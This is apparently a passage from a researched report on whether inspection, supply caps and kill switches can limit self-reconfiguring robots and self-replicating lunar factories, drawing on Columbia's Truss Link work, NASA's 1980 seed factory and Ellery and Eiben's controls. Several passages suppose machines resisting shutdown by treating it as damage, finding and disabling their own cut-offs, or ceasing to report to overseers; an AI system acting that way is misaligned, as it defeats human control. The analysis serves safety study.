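The absence of tetrahedra is harder to interpret. Wyder and colleagues argue that more simulated runs would eventually have produced one, because the physical bars formed one. That is probably true, but getting none in 2,000 runs is compatible with a chance per run of one in 700 or one in a billion. The percentages for the flat shapes may be too high, because the starting area favoured the diamond, as the team acknowledges, and the simulated magnets pulled too strongly when more than two ends met.

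### How much help the robots had

People controlled the physical robots from a keyboard, either moving individual bars or starting a prepared script, such as one that makes a tetrahedron topple. Each script works only for the shape it was written for, so a robot that changes its body needs a new control program before it can make full use of the change.

The course also helped a great deal. The team used simulation to find terrain that made the fold into a tetrahedron likely, then built it. The operator still needed 43 attempts, during which the team adjusted the course five times.

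A flat robot needs this help because its motors push only sideways. Wyder, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring environment exploitation for self-reconfiguration in modular robotics*, give the total force needed to raise the middle of a flattened tetrahedron as

F = mg / sin α,

where mg is the weight to be lifted and α is the angle between the rising bars and the floor. At 30 degrees the bars must push with twice that weight, at 10 degrees with almost six times, and at 1 degree with 57 times. At zero no force is enough. The team tested this with a larger robot, the Variable Topology Truss, whose bars weigh 2.8 kilograms and extend to more than two metres. It crawled flat onto a 20-centimetre box, which raised its centre, and then pushed itself up into a tetrahedron.

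An inspector who tested that robot on a level floor could correctly report that it was unable to stand up, but the report would no longer be true once the robot reached a ramp outside. Wyder, Bae and colleagues concede that their test environments were contrived, and they leave it to future work to show that robots can find and use such features in real environments.

The robots also depended on people to supply their modules. They can absorb only ready-made, compatible ones, and as Krywko points out, they cannot turn plastic and old batteries into new bars, whereas the lunar factories that some engineers have proposed would make parts from raw material. Wyder told Krywko that the system has no real-world use yet. In the Financial Times' *Can we make robots that eat other robots?*, Mark Yim, a pioneer of modular robots at the University of Pennsylvania, says of the whole field, "They can't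 do anything, they're super expensive and they break all the time."

Other groups are automating some of what the Columbia operators did by hand. *Self-Reconfiguration Planning for Deformable Quadrilateral Modular Robots* (2026) presents an algorithm that takes a starting shape and a target shape and works out which connections to make and break, and in what order. Seven physical modules carried out its plan. In *MODUR*, Gu, Lam and colleagues (2025) describe modules that can both rearrange themselves and change their own shape, so a complete list of connections would not fully describe the robot's body.

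### Robots that help to build robots

The Columbia team could use one tetrahedron with a stick to make more tetrahedra. The robot sat on a platform above a narrow gap and lowered its stick to a triangle and a star below, which had joined at one point. It lifted that point, and the star's two free bars shuffled across to the triangle's other corners to complete a new tetrahedron. Six bars weigh about 16.5 newtons, more than one magnetic joint can hold, so the robot had to brace its stick against the edge of the gap.

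The team ran 61 trials of this method. The last ten, after the final change to the set-up, produced three tetrahedra. These results are too few to show that the method is more reliable than the ledge, where the successful attempt was the sixth after the final adjustment. But the helper stays in place and can assist the next robot.

The lower-level rule fails here as it does in the worked example. Suppose an inspector sets a robot's level by counting its bars. The seven-bar robot helps to make a six-bar robot, one level below itself, as the rule requires. The new robot then picks up a loose bar and reaches level seven. Because it gains a full level after it is made, the process could continue until the bars ran out. The team demonstrated both steps, but separately and with a person controlling the robots, so nobody has yet run the whole cycle.

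*Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a newer project from the same laboratory, aims directly at making robots that copy themselves. Each module has two triangular segments, with motorised joints and magnetic ends. A parent robot of three or five modules crawls to the same number of spare modules and picks them up one after another. The spares fold into the parent's shape while still attached, and the two robots then move against each other until the magnets between them separate. The offspring is made entirely of the spare modules, so the parent keeps all of its own.

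A person again steered, and judged by eye whether each module had docked. The team reports one success for each of the two shapes. The offspring could walk, but nobody has tested whether it can produce another generation.

The offspring has the same level as its parent, so the lower-level rule would forbid this build. The ban would be hard to enforce. If inspectors certify modules as they leave the factory, they will never see the offspring, which is assembled later, outside the factory.

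### What an inspector of one bar could certify

The simplest certificate would cover a single bar. The inspector would measure its weight, speed and grip, and find that it cannot steer or climb. These findings would remain true of every bar in the finished robot, but the inspector would learn very little from them about what the robot could do.

An inspector can learn something about the assembly by measuring a single bar. Wyder and colleagues calculated that a tetrahedron can topple itself to pick up another bar only if its bars can extend by more than 41.5 per cent. Truss Links extend by 53 per cent. A mechanical stop limiting each bar to 39 centimetres would keep them below the threshold, and the inspector could check it without seeing a tetrahedron. But the stop would remove only one ability from one shape, and an owner might be able to take it out.

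A more cautious inspector could certify each bar for the largest structure its connectors permit, but the connectors set no maximum size. Three-dimensional shapes become prone to failure when more than four ends meet at a point, while a flat square net needs only four at each point and can be any size. Weight and strength limit what can stand up, but people have already assembled a 15-bar robot by hand. Rating every bar for the largest structure anyone might build would put a 280-gram bar in the same class as a crane.

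The inspector could instead limit the number of bars in one place and examine every connected pattern they could form. Three bars can form three patterns: a chain, a triangle and a star. Four can form five: a chain, a square, a four-pointed star, a triangle with a tail, and a three-pointed star with one arm twice as long. OEIS's *Number of connected graphs with n edges*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of number sequences, gives the number of patterns for more bars.

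| Bars allowed | Patterns using all of them | Patterns using that many or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 10 |
| 5 | 12 | 22 |
| 6 | 30 | 52 |
| 7 | 79 | 131 |
| 8 | 227 | 358 |
| 15 | 1,867,871 | about 2.5 million |

Bars of limited length cannot form some of these patterns, and the magnets could not hold others together. But each pattern can take many poses, and a robot's surroundings affect what it can do in any of them. The count would also rise quickly with more than one kind of module. An asymmetrical seven-bar shape would come in 128 versions if each bar could be either of two kinds. Wyder told Krywko that the team is working on modules with various sensors.

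Modules with more places to connect are much harder to inspect, because they can form far more designs. In *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs*, Yu, Matthews and colleagues (2025) built robots from jointed legs that can each roll and jump on their own. A leg has 18 docking points, so two legs can join in 435 ways, three in hundreds of thousands and five in hundreds of billions. A computer searched these designs for fast, efficient walkers, training a new control program for each candidate in simulation. The physical versions walked over sand, gravel and tree roots. An inspector could use a similar search to look for dangerous designs, but failing to find one among hundreds of billions would be weak evidence that none existed.

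A limit of five bars looks the most useful for Truss Links. A rigid three-dimensional frame with freely turning joints needs at least six bars, so five cannot make a tetrahedron, whatever the surroundings or control program. An inspector could also realistically test all 22 patterns.

### Locks, keyed parts and limits on supply

One way to enforce such a limit is to put a lock on each connector. The legs in Yu and colleagues' robots have a crude lock, since people must bolt them together and the robots cannot yet absorb modules by themselves. The bolts hold firmly enough for jumping, but a dexterous robot with a screwdriver could probably undo them.

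The Variable Topology Truss has a powered latch. One motor stops the end of a bar from rotating while the robot crawls into position, and another closes a lever over the joint. In the test by Wyder, Bae and colleagues, one triangle of bars docked with another in about four and a half minutes. The latch opens and closes on command, so using it as a safety device would add another software limit that the manufacturer or an intruder could remove.

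When a Truss Link's battery runs low, the bar automatically contracts and withdraws both magnets, releasing its connections so the robot can drop it and pick up a replacement. The team showed this with a walking stick. A safer design might keep the magnets withdrawn until the bar received permission to connect, but nobody appears to have built one.

A lock that allowed only some shapes would also need a way to detect the robot's current shape. In simulation, Wyder and colleagues identified shapes by treating each bar as a line and each cluster of magnets as a point, then comparing the resulting patterns. The simulation supplies the exact position of every magnet, but the physical connectors carry no signals, so a real bar cannot detect what it is attached to.

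Keyed parts avoid this problem because their shape determines what fits. In 1959 the psychiatrist Lionel Penrose and his son Roger cut interlocking pieces from plywood and shook them in a sack. According to the Financial Times, loose pieces joined only after the Penroses added a seed, and the joined pieces copied its shape. A part's shape can therefore control assembly without electronics, although the Penroses used it to make copying possible.

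By contrast, any end of a Columbia module can join any other. If each bar instead had a plug at one end and a socket at the other, and each socket accepted only one plug, three or more bars could form only a chain or a ring. The number of possible patterns would fall from 79 to two for seven bars, and from almost 1.9 million to two for fifteen. The designer would lose the star and the tetrahedron, among others, but a cheap adapter with several sockets would bring them back. Some older bar robots, such as Morpho and Odin, needed separate connector cubes to join their modules, so an authority could have restricted the cubes instead of the bars.

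Nobody has tested a cap on module supply as a safety measure, but the experiments suggest how low the caps would have to be. Five Truss Links cannot make a tetrahedron, and a three-module budding robot cannot copy itself unless at least six modules are within reach, counting its own. The cap would have to apply to a place rather than to an owner or a robot, because modules can crawl and one robot can pick up what another has dropped. Two neighbours with five Truss Links each would together have enough for a tetrahedron with a stick.

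Each bar costs more than $200 in materials, which discourages large collections for now. But Wyder and colleagues designed the bar around off-the-shelf components so that others could reproduce it, and they have published the build instructions and software, so a cap on sales would not stop people from making their own.

Every bar takes its commands from a central server over Wi-Fi, so the server could do some of the counting. It could block commands to a sixth bar, but the owner could get around this by changing the software or starting a second server. The magnets are also permanent, so a bar that receives no commands can still attach to one that does.

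## A lunar starter factory that builds up its own industry

A cap on modules can limit Truss Link robots because the bars cannot make more bars. A factory that made its own parts from local ground material could exceed any such cap. Space engineers have designed factories like this for the Moon since 1980. In most of these designs, the equipment that lands is a small fraction of the industry that exists decades later, so an inspection before launch would cover very little of it.

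### NASA's 100-tonne seed

In the summer of 1980, a team of researchers met at the University of Santa Clara in California to work out for NASA how machines that copy themselves could industrialise the Moon. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, published the team's design for a factory that grows from a landed "seed". The seed weighs 100 tonnes, very roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe its eight subsystems:

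- radio beacons that help the mobile robots find their position
- five paving robots that melt lunar soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs
- mining robots that dig up soil, haul it in and take away the waste
- a chemical section that extracts useful elements from the soil
- a fabrication section that casts and cuts parts and makes electronics
- an assembly section that puts the parts together
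- a canopy of solar cells over the whole site
- a central computer

The seed takes a year to set up. It is then a disc 120 metres across that runs on 1.7 megawatts and can make 100 tonnes of its own components a year, enough for a complete copy. Freitas and Zachary admit that these estimates are crude, and the team chose the mass and the copying time partly because earlier studies had used similar figures. The Space Studies Institute's *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* reports a different estimate, from a workshop, that a 37-tonne installation could copy its main equipment in 90 days.

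Freitas and Zachary distinguish replication, which produces a complete physical copy, from growth, which adds mass to the original machine without changing its design. The NASA seed mainly grows, expanding outwards to a planned adult size before it makes products or builds new seeds for other sites. An inspector who watched only for copies would miss a thousandfold increase in the factory's size. An adult factory could also gain new abilities. *LMF Chemical Processing Sector*, an appendix to the study, notes that the factory could install a whole new series of equipment, for instance to extract platinum. *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration*, a 2024 conference abstract, proposes an even smaller seed of 10 tonnes that grows to 100 tonnes before it copies itself, so nine-tenths of the mature factory would never have been inspected on Earth.

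The speed of expansion depends on how the factories work together. If each one makes a copy of itself every year after the set-up year, there are 131,072 of them after 18 years. If they help to build each other's copies, and new machinery starts work before the rest of its factory is complete, the time T in years needed to reach N factories is

T = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N.

After 18 years there would then be almost 37 million factories, about 280 times as many. They would produce close to 4 billion tonnes a year, roughly the output of all human industry when Freitas and Zachary wrote. They would cover only about 1 per cent of the Moon, but crowding could slow their growth much earlier. Freitas and Merkle explain that identical hexagonal factories, packed side by side, can double for only five generations before the inner ones have no free edge. Engineers could postpone this by starting new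 sites far apart.

### How much of itself a factory can make

Closure is the share of a manufacturing system's parts, materials and energy that it can produce itself. Studies before NASA's concluded that factories in space could reach 90 to 96 per cent closure. Engineers call the remaining items "vitamin parts", because the system needs only small amounts of them but fails without them. They include computer chips, ball bearings and precision instruments.

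Each machine that fills a gap has parts of its own, which may need further machines. Full closure requires this sequence to end, and Freitas and Zachary show that it can. Suppose a design starts with 1,000 kinds of part, and making each kind requires half a new kind on average. The list grows by 500, then 250, then 125, and levels off at about 2,000. If each kind required 0.9 of a new one, the list would level off at 10,000, and if each required one or more, it would grow without limit.

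Rare elements cause a similar problem. For each element n, Freitas and Zachary calculate how many kilograms of soil the factory must process to make one kilogram of itself:

Rₙ = Oₙ / (Eₙ × Iₙ)

Here Oₙ is the element's share of the factory, Iₙ is its share of the soil, and Eₙ is the fraction of it that the chemical plant extracts. If the plant extracts 93 per cent of an element that makes up 1 per cent of the factory but only 0.1 per cent of the soil, it needs almost 11 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of factory. The element that requires the most soil determines the total.

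A factory that used all 84 elements common in industry would have to process nearly three tonnes of soil for each kilogram of its copy, and copying itself would take 100 to 1,000 years. The NASA team therefore designed the seed around 18 elements, which reduced the soil needed to 45 kilograms. Closure above 90 per cent needs only 2 to 14 kilograms, so the last tenth requires much more soil, and Freitas and Zachary suggest that importing it may be cheaper. Freitas and Merkle note that the team still aimed for 100 per cent closure of materials, parts and energy, and included a 7-tonne chip-making plant in the seed. The team did not insist on closure of information, so people on Earth could keep supplying some of the control.

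### A plan that starts with crude machines

A plan first published in 2013 avoids landing 100 tonnes at once. In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) propose landing a first set of equipment that weighs 7.7 tonnes and cannot copy itself. It contains a power station, five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots. The printers together make 4 kilograms of parts an hour.

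The first machines made on the Moon would be worse than the ones that made them. The refinery could produce only crude alloys at first, so these second-generation machines would have to be 2.5 times as heavy to do the same job. Metzger and colleagues compare them to the machinery of the 1700s. The lunar industry would then modernize its machines over a few decades. This should go faster than it did on Earth, because engineers already know how the later machines work.

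| Generation | What it can make | Share of electronics made on the Moon | Weight for the same job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Gases, water, crude alloys, ceramics, solar cells | None | 1 |
| 2.0 | The same, in larger amounts | None | 2.5 |
| 2.5 | Also plastics, rubbers and some chemicals | A few crude components | 2.5 |
| 3.0 | Also simple fabrics and circuit boards | 90% | 1.5 |
| 4.0 | Also advanced materials and chip-making machines | 95% | 1 |
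| 5.0 | Also chips, and robots for the asteroid belt | 99% | 1 |
| 6.0 | Everything it needs | 100% | 1 |

At first, people on Earth operate the robots by remote control, with a delay of about two and a half seconds. The robots gradually take over and are almost fully autonomous by the sixth generation.

Metzger and colleagues modelled the plan in a spreadsheet. If the machines run at full speed, people must land 41 tonnes in total, and the industry ends with as much as 40,000 tonnes of machinery and 100,000 humanoid robots. If they run at half speed, people land only 12 tonnes over about 20 years, and the industry ends with 156 tonnes of machinery and 60 robots. After that it needs nothing from Earth. If its energy use then triples every year, it overtakes the United States within 11 years.

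These results depend heavily on a few assumptions:

- Each printer makes half a kilogram of parts an hour. Commercial printers managed only 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms when the team wrote, and at such speeds a generation could last as long as ten years. The team expects casting to make up the difference.
- The machines have sunlight for 70 per cent of the time, which is possible only near the lunar poles. At 40 per cent, growth falls to less than a tenth.
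- The robots assemble machines at a certain speed. If they take three times as long, the landed mass rises to 83 tonnes, or the plan takes another six to eight years.

The model leaves out the cost of developing the technology and the wages of the people operating the robots. Some of its other assumptions are cautious, such as retiring most machines after one generation even though many would probably still work. A later paper, *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016), still calls the approach feasible but projects that it will take several decades.

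### Why inspecting each machine misses the rise

This plan is a harder test of a limit applied at build time than a single self-copying robot would be. An excavator only digs, a refinery only makes metal and a printer only makes parts, so none of them can build another machine alone. An inspector who tested them one at a time would give each a very low score for building ability. Von Neumann's minimum size for a machine that can build its equal would apply only to the whole collection.

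Suppose the inspector instead scores machines by work done per kilogram, with the first generation at 100. The second generation scores 40, so the lower-level rule allows it. The third scores 67, higher than its builders' 40, so the rule forbids it and the plan stops. The rule seems to work here, even though it allows the second generation to be built.

But the rule works only if the inspector compares each new machine with individual existing ones. Excavators, chemical plants, printers and robots all help build a refinery, so the inspector could reasonably treat the whole installation as the builder. Any new refinery would then rank far below its builder and pass. The installation would become more capable with every machine it added, even though each one complied with the rule.

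A ban on self-replication would not cover this plan either. Metzger and colleagues avoid the term "self-replicator" because their industry might never copy itself, even at full closure. Each generation can make something more advanced instead of a copy of itself, and one laboratory could make the chips for every site on the Moon.

### How output depends on imports

Electronics are the main item still supplied from Earth. They make up about 390 kilograms of the first set, or 5 per cent of its mass. If everything else came from the Moon, 10 tonnes of imported electronics would be enough for 25 such sets. If 90 per cent of the electronics were also made there, the same shipment would be enough for 256 sets, and at 99 per cent, more than 2,500.

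More generally, if a system has closure c and people send it I tonnes of parts a year, it can build at most I / (1 − c) tonnes of machinery a year. The table applies this to an imaginary 100-tonne factory that could otherwise double its mass every year. The factory receives up to 10 tonnes of parts a year and cannot save any for later.

| Closure | Most it can build in a year (tonnes) | Mass after ten years (tonnes) |
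|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 1,100 |
| 96% | 250 | 2,400 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 7,600 |
| 99.9% | 10,000 | 42,800 |
| 100% | No limit from imports | 102,400 |

The factory grows by the same amount every year at 90 per cent closure, but doubles every year at 100 per cent. An import limit set when closure was 90 per cent would allow ten times as much construction if closure reached 99 per cent, so the authority that set it might wrongly think it had the industry under control. One new machine might raise closure that much by making a part people used to send.

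Metzger and colleagues aim for full closure mainly because of the cost of launching computer chips. If the lunar industry could never make its own chips, people would have to launch an exponentially growing mass of them, which would become too expensive within a few decades.

### Doubts about metals, energy and electronics

Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, argues that such plans give too little attention to how raw soil becomes finished parts. Marinko, who worked in industrial process engineering, is writing about probes that copy themselves on asteroids, where useful minerals are difficult to concentrate because the usual methods rely on gravity, water or air. This objection is weaker for the Moon, which has some gravity and has ice at its poles.

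The next objection, which applies to both places, is that furnaces need heat-resistant linings, and making a lining takes a furnace. Marinko knows of no study that works through this loop process by process. The NASA appendix lists suitable materials that a factory could get from lunar soil, such as alumina and magnesia, and gives chemical reactions for nearly everything the seed needs. But it leaves some of the most important details open. It doesn't specify how to extract boron, which the seed needs for its electronics, because nobody knew enough about boron on the Moon. It also acknowledges that a rigorous proof of closure would require the exact mass of every element in every machine.

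The NASA study's design aimed for 100 per cent closure, not the 90 to 96 per cent that Marinko says it assumed. The criticism of the last few per cent still stands, because the hardest items to make are in that share. Even wire insulation is a problem, because on Earth nearly all of it is plastic from the petrochemical industry, and alternatives such as glass fibre and ceramics are heavy and brittle. Metzger and colleagues would make plastics from the carbon in polar ice. Chips are much harder. A modern chip factory uses tens of thousands of specialised inputs, and Marinko doubts that anyone could shrink one to fit into a 100-tonne seed. The 2013 plan partly avoids this by importing chips for years and then making simpler ones, but it still has to reach full closure eventually.

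Energy is a simpler problem in principle, because the factory can use sunlight, but how much it needs is uncertain. Freitas and Zachary estimate between 0.47 and 11.5 megawatts for the same seed. At the top of that range, the solar canopy would have to be more than 300 metres across instead of 120, and the factory would have to make the extra solar cells each time it copied itself.

By 2026, engineers had demonstrated several of the individual steps, all on Earth. NASA and its partners tested lunar excavators in the field and produced oxygen from volcanic soil on Mauna Kea in Hawaii in 2008 and 2010. Other researchers separated minerals from simulated lunar soil in preliminary tests.

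Assembly has also advanced. The 1980 team proposed a demonstration in which one robot arm would build a second from about two dozen ready-made subassemblies, and the second would build a third. Freitas and Merkle report that a laboratory at Johns Hopkins University achieved a significant part of this 22 years later, with small LEGO robots made from four complex parts. By its end, the plan by Metzger and colleagues needs robots that learn from success and failure, which they expected to exist by 2030. The robots that practise making espresso and assembling boxes already learn this way, so autonomy now looks like a smaller obstacle than metallurgy. Nobody has yet joined mining, refining, chip-making and assembly into a loop that needs no outside parts.

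### Limits on the whole installation

Because limits on each machine don't prevent the whole collection from gaining capability, an authority could limit the collection directly. The simplest limit would be a cap on total mass. This would stop a factory from growing to 40,000 tonnes, but not from becoming self-sufficient at a much lower mass. In the half-speed version of the 2013 plan, total mass stays near 100 tonnes for several generations while the industry goes from importing all its electronics to making them all. By the end it can make everything it needs at 156 tonnes, so it would never reach a cap of 160 tonnes. The cap could still prevent the rapid growth that comes next, but only if somebody could enforce it on an industry that no longer depended on Earth.

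An energy limit would restrict how much the installation could make in a year, by an amount that depends heavily on the design. NASA's seed uses about 149 kilowatt-hours for each kilogram it produces, while the first set in the 2013 plan uses about 16, although it makes no electronics. Under a limit of 1.7 megawatts, NASA's seed could make 100 tonnes a year and the 2013 set more than 900. The authority would also have to control the machines that make solar cells, because in the model the cells produce far more power than the industry needs, and the surplus grows exponentially.

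One advantage of electrical power is that people can cut it off. Freitas and Gilbreath suggest a remote signal that disconnects one factory, a group or all of them. They expect this to be easier than controlling living things, which generate energy in every cell. *Management and Control of Self-Replicating Systems* (von Tiesenhausen, 1982) describes a system that manages a whole field of factories with one shared power supply and controls their numbers, growth rate and stopping point. However, in the same scheme each factory's most basic task is to keep itself working, and this nominally overrides everything else. A designer would have to make sure a factory did not treat a shutdown as damage to repair.

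Freitas and Gilbreath also propose a counter in the building instructions that ends copying after a set number of generations. *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) considers a similar limit modelled on telomeres, the caps on chromosomes that shorten as cells divide. The counter has to limit generations as well as the number of copies each factory makes. If the only limit were two copies per factory, there would be 3 factories after one round, 7 after two and 15 after three, and the number would keep roughly doubling. Even a counter that limited both would not register the growth of a single factory, and the 2013 plan might not produce any copies for it to count.

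A limit on imports is more promising because people on Earth hold the supplies. Cutting off salt or metal would work the same way as cutting off chips if the installation could not find or make a substitute. The missing item also has to be hard to smuggle. Freitas and Gilbreath discuss selling a "mule" factory, which manufactures goods but lacks some software or process that it needs to copy itself. They predict a black market in "bootstrap kits" that supply the missing piece, and they doubt that any government or company could hold the technology back for long.

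An import limit would also need a ban on the machines that make imports unnecessary. In the 2013 plan, those are mainly the chipmaking machines, which appear in the fourth generation. They are large and specialised, and the plan needs only one laboratory for them, so checking for them would be much easier for inspectors than scoring every excavator and printer. The ban would have to take effect before the fifth generation, when the industry starts making its own chips and people on Earth lose most of their control over supplies.

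Controls inside the factory are less secure than withholding a part it cannot make. Freitas and Gilbreath list four abilities that a machine would probably need to find and disable its own cut-off: forming new concepts, inspecting itself, writing programs and rebuilding its own hardware. A factory that repairs itself without people must already be able to inspect and rebuild itself, and language models now write control programs for robots. If people withhold such a part, none of these abilities will help the factory until it finds a replacement.

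## A lunar replicator designed not to learn or evolve

Cutting off a supply can stop a lunar industry from growing, but it doesn't limit what the existing machines learn. Alex Ellery, a space engineer at Carleton University in Canada, and A. E. Eiben, who helped devise the Triangle of Life, tried to control both. Their paper *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* (2019) proposes six controls for a machine that copies itself on the Moon. It is probably the most explicit published attempt to keep a replicator's capability at the level its designers set.

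| Control | Later gain it would prevent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Central manufacture | Machines building their own helpers | Changes to machines already at work |
| Withheld salt | Accumulation of new machines and some spare parts | Stored, recycled or locally extracted salt |
| Withheld metals | Accumulation of new machines and some spare parts | Stockpiles and other deposits |
| Fixed neural weights | Learning by practice | New circuits printed from new instructions |
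| Receive-only communication | Sharing skills and computing power | Instructions sent from outside |
| Error-correcting codes | Accidental changes that offspring inherit | Deliberate changes, and errors in the hardware |

Nothing in the table directly stops a machine from rebuilding its own body. If someone sent the instructions, a machine with a printer and some metal could make itself a longer arm.

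The machine doesn't exist yet, so nobody has been able to test the controls on a working replicator. It would centre on a 3D printer that reads instructions from magnetic memory and makes parts from lunar materials. By 2019 Ellery's group had nearly finished printing an electric motor but had not managed a vacuum tube, which the machine needs for its electronics. Ellery (2025), in *Building Out a Self-Sufficient Industrial Ecology from Aluminium Production on the Moon*, reports a laboratory process that turns simulated lunar soil into aluminium wire for printing.

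### Growth with and without a central factory

Ellery and Eiben give the population P after m generations as

P = (1 + r) + (1 + r)² + … + (1 + r)ᵐ,

where r is the number of offspring each machine makes per generation. Their lunar plan has two offspring and 13 generations, which gives about two million machines (2.4 million if one works out the sum exactly).

The sum counts most machines more than once. If every machine, old or new, makes two copies per generation, the population triples each time, so the total is just the last term, 3¹³, or about 1.6 million. Ellery used this simpler formula in 2022 for the same example. The overcount hardly matters for safety, but the assumption that old machines keep copying matters a great deal. If each machine made two copies and then stopped for good, there would be only 16,383 machines after 13 generations.

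Central manufacture would slow growth far more. A single factory that built two machines per generation would have made 26 by the end. Eiben had already designed such a system for robots meant to evolve. Their designs can mix freely, but only one facility can build the resulting robots. People can shut the facility down, although the robots it has already built keep working. Ellery and Eiben call central manufacture their most aggressive control but reject it as impractical because it gives up most of the benefit of replication. They rely mainly on the supply cut-offs and the error-correcting codes.

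### Salt from Earth and metals from one mine

Sodium chloride (table salt) is scarce on the Moon. In *Life without organic molecules* (2018), Ellery called the need to import it "the only fly in the ointment" but added that people could shut down replication by withholding it. They could also withhold tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium, which one central site would supply from the remains of metallic asteroids near the lunar south pole.

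| Supply withheld | What the machines could no longer make |
|---|---|
| Salt | Aluminium-nickel-cobalt magnets, light sensors, pressure sensors, clear glass, silicone plastics and oils, drilling mud, binder for lunar soil |
| Metals | Ferrite magnets, light sensors, tool steel, cathodes for vacuum tubes, the magnetic alloy permalloy, the wiring alloy kovar |

Without salt, the machines also could not renew the electrolyte and electrodes they need to extract metal from lunar minerals. Ellery and Eiben list motors among the losses from cutting off either salt or metal, because motors need magnets. Motors are a sensible target, since *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* (Ellery, 2020) treats them as the critical component of a self-replicating machine. Cutting off metal looks more thorough because it would stop production of both kinds of magnet, whereas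 machines without salt might be able to switch to ferrite magnets until they ran out of metal.

How quickly the salt cut-off works depends on how well the machines recycle. They use salt mainly to make reagents, which they recover and reuse. If they lose 10 per cent of their salt each year, half of it is gone in under seven years, but at 1 per cent it takes 69 years. Each new machine needs its own salt, so growth should slow long before the old machines stop. Still, engineers who reduce waste to save on launches also weaken the cut-off.

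The machines might eventually find a local source of chlorine. Slides by Ellery on NASA's website list traces of it on the Moon. At about 30 parts per million, a kilogram would take at least 33 tonnes of soil, but NASA's 1980 seed would have processed about 4,500 tonnes a year to copy itself, and that soil would contain about 135 kilograms of chlorine. A machine that could not learn would be unlikely to discover how to extract it, though people could still send it the method.

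Ellery and Eiben concede that central supply hubs become traffic bottlenecks as the population grows. Opening a second hub would shorten the queues but give the authorities another site to guard. They note that withholding salt would not work on Mars. Ellery considers only the error-correcting codes suitable for interstellar probes.

### Circuits that cannot learn

Vacuum tubes are easier to make from lunar materials than computer chips, but they are bulky, and even a modest processor has about 2,200 logic gates. Ellery and Eiben would instead print small analogue neural networks, each for one job. Engineers would train each network beforehand, and the printer would build the resulting weights into the circuit. The group has tested a circuit of two artificial neurons, which steered a desktop robot around obstacles.

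Without learning circuitry, such a network would perform its task no better after a year of practice than on its first day. An inspector could then expect a learning delta of about zero, which no one can promise for a robot in a learning fleet.

However, no two printed analogue circuits are quite the same, so someone or something has to adjust the weights after printing. Ellery and Eiben admit that this conflicts with the ban on learning, but they don't resolve the conflict. A separate test bench could perhaps tune each circuit once and then cut the wires it used. But the machines would have to copy the bench too, or all share a single one, which would become another bottleneck.

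The printer creates a larger gap because the memory holds the pattern for the next circuit. Even if the weights in a finished circuit are fixed, anyone who changes the memory can have the machine print itself a different brain. Ellery's 2022 paper suggests using core rope memory to prevent this if the instructions never need to change. In core rope memory, a wire woven through a magnetic core stands for 1 and a wire that goes around it stands for 0, so no software update could alter the instructions, even to correct a dangerous fault.

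Ellery and Eiben mention receive-only communication as a control but do not develop it. It would stop the machines from uploading experience to a shared store, as AGIBOT's robots do, and from combining their computing power. Freitas and Merkle similarly advise against letting replicators of different kinds exchange design information. Receive-only machines would still obey whoever sent them instructions, as in the broadcast architecture.

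A ban on transmitting could also make the machines harder to supervise. In *Robot Evolution*, Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021) think evolving robots are more likely to stop sharing data about their operation than to find a new way to reproduce. They suggest a compulsory recorder like those in aircraft. If lunar machines had to report to people by radio, each would need a transmitter, and other machines might pick up its signals.

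A machine with fixed weights also has to cope with whatever it meets. That may be feasible on a surveyed part of the Moon, but Ellery (2025) argues in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* that an interstellar probe will need sufficiently capable artificial intelligence, with limits on the harm it can do. Such limits are much looser than a ban on learning and harder to inspect.

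### Error correction in the building instructions

A replicator's offspring can inherit errors in its instructions, so Ellery and Eiben want the machines to find and repair them. One of the simplest codes they mention is the Hamming (7,4) code, which stores four bits of data with three extra check bits. Number the seven positions from 1 to 7 and put the check bits at positions 1, 2 and 4. Each check bit makes the number of 1s in its group even:

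- Check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- Check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- Check 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

The data 1011 becomes 0110011. If radiation flips the fifth bit, the word becomes 0110111. Checks 1 and 4 then fail, and since 1 + 4 = 5, the machine flips the fifth bit back. If the fifth and sixth bits both flip, checks 1 and 2 fail instead. The machine then wrongly flips the third bit, and the result is a wrong word that passes every check.

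Stronger codes correct several errors at once. A code that spacecraft use adds 32 check symbols to every 223 symbols of data and can repair up to 16 wrong symbols. Each symbol is eight bits long, so a burst of damage that corrupts all eight bits of a symbol counts as one error. Engineers can apply one code on top of another until errors are as rare as they like, but each layer takes more memory.

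Ellery and Eiben say that copying human DNA produces about one error in 100 million, and that space systems routinely achieve one in a billion. They want one in a million billion for the replicator, because up to a million machines will each hold a copy of its instructions. If the instructions were 10 million bits long, they would fill ten cubic metres of magnetic core memory. Making a million copies would then introduce about 10,000 errors at a rate of one in a billion bits, but there would be only about a 1 per cent chance of any error at the rate they want.

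Such rates are plausible, given how rarely error-correcting computer memory fails. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) makes this argument even for probes that explore the whole galaxy, which would take about 100 billion replications.

For damage that an error-correcting code can't repair, Freitas and Merkle describe a checksum that works as an activation key. If the checksum is wrong, the machine stops all construction or marks itself for disposal. This seems necessary because a lunar factory that keeps building from damaged instructions is worse than one that stops. Neither the code nor the checksum protects against a person who changes the instructions and then recalculates the check bits.

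Ellery and Eiben acknowledge that their codes may only slow evolution, because errors will eventually get through if the population grows large enough. They therefore also want to limit the number of generations. But the machine itself stores this limit, and they would protect it with redundant copies and codes, so each safeguard depends on the other.

### Errors that never touch the instructions

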